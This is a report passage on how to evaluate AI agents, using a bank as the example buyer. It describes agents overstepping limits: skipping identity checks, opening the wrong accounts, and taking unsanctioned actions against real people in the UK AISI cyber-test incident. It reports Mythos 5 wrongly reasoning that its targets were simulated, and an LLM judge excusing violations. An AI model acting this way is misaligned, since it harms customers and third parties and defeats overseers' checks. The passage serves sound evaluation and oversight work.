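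Whether output tests are enough depends on what the evaluator needs to know. A bank choosing a chatbot wants to know how often it will give customers wrong answers, and output tests measure that directly. An auditor looking for a deliberately planted backdoor or a dangerous hidden capability has a much stronger case for inside access. The credit experiment suggests that it is useful to combine the two methods, inspecting the model to decide where to look and then running a black-box test to check whether the fault appears with realistic inputs. Some outside evaluators may soon be able to do more of both. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with third parties, amid doubts about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence.

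### Harmful steps behind a correct answer

Agents often make a long sequence of tool calls before they reply. Suppose a customer asks the bank's agent to refund a 15-euro fee, and the agent replies that it has done so. The refund is correct and the message is polite. But before replying, the agent opened another customer's account and skipped the identity check. A judge that reads only the final message will miss both errors and pass the response.

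*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) observes that safety evaluations of agents concentrate on final outcomes and ignore unsafe intermediate actions and privacy risks. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, had received a perfect score from a test that checks the final state of a database and the agent's last message. In 48 of these runs (83 per cent), the agent had broken at least one procedural rule. Many such violations are trivial. A very common one was messaging the user and calling a tool at the same time, which the instructions forbade. The share of runs with harmful steps is therefore probably much lower.

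The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes a more serious case: a cybersecurity evaluation in which agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs (8 per cent). Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21 per cent), and one was among the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3 per cent). The institute found no resulting real-world harm. A grader that checked only whether the agents had solved the challenge would have recorded none of these actions.

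The rates don't carry over to ordinary products. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, and mistakes in some of the task instructions made the challenge look harder than it was. Some agents also used what others had left behind, so the runs were not independent and a standard confidence interval would be too narrow. Models may also behave differently when they treat their situation as a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found that in simulated repeats of the incident, Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated.

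### Records that stop short of the weights

AISI discovered the incident without needing the models' weights. Its security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers, and staff reviewed the recorded runs with software and by hand. Because it had kept older records, it could also look for earlier cases. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, it has scanned around 40,000 past transcripts.

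A bank can often obtain similar records for its own systems, or make them a condition of purchase:

| Record | What the bank can check |
|---|---|
| Tool calls, with their arguments and results | Whether the agent opened the right account and verified the customer before paying |
| Retrieved passages | Whether a wrong fee came from an outdated document or from the model |
| Network and database logs | Whether anything happened that the conversation doesn't mention |
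| Model version and hidden instructions | Whether an update coincided with a change in behaviour |

Retrieved passages would have helped Verify AI confirm that facts were invented in the road-safety trial. The bank could also use them to work out what to repair. If a document is outdated, the bank needs to update the fee in it, but if the model misread a correct document, the bank may need to change the model's instructions or replace the model.

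Records of an agent's actions help only if they are checked properly. *Claw-Eval* (2026) gave an LLM judge the full transcript of each agent run, including every tool call and the code of the grading program. The judge still missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the full grading system had found, or 44 per cent. With so few violations, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 28 to 63 per cent. When the judge was also given the server's audit logs, it missed the same 12 violations and raised two false alarms. It sometimes excused violations instead of applying the rules. The full system caught those 12 with fixed rules that compare the details of each tool call with what the task allows.

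The bank might have a rule that no payment may precede a successful identity check. Ordinary software can test that on every run without a language model. A judge is more useful when an action needs interpretation, for example to decide whether a message puts unfair pressure on a customer. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) divides the work this way. It counts a run as unsafe if the agent carried out at least one forbidden action, and excludes actions that were only proposed or were blocked by the system. A bank may want to count blocked actions separately, because they show how much safety depends on the block.

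That study also excludes runs where the judge found no violation but couldn't reach a decision, and it tracks how many runs the judge could grade. This count matters because exclusions can distort the rate. If the judge finds 10 of 100 runs unsafe and can't decide on another 20, the reported rate is 10 out of 80, or 12.5 per cent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 10 to 30 per cent.
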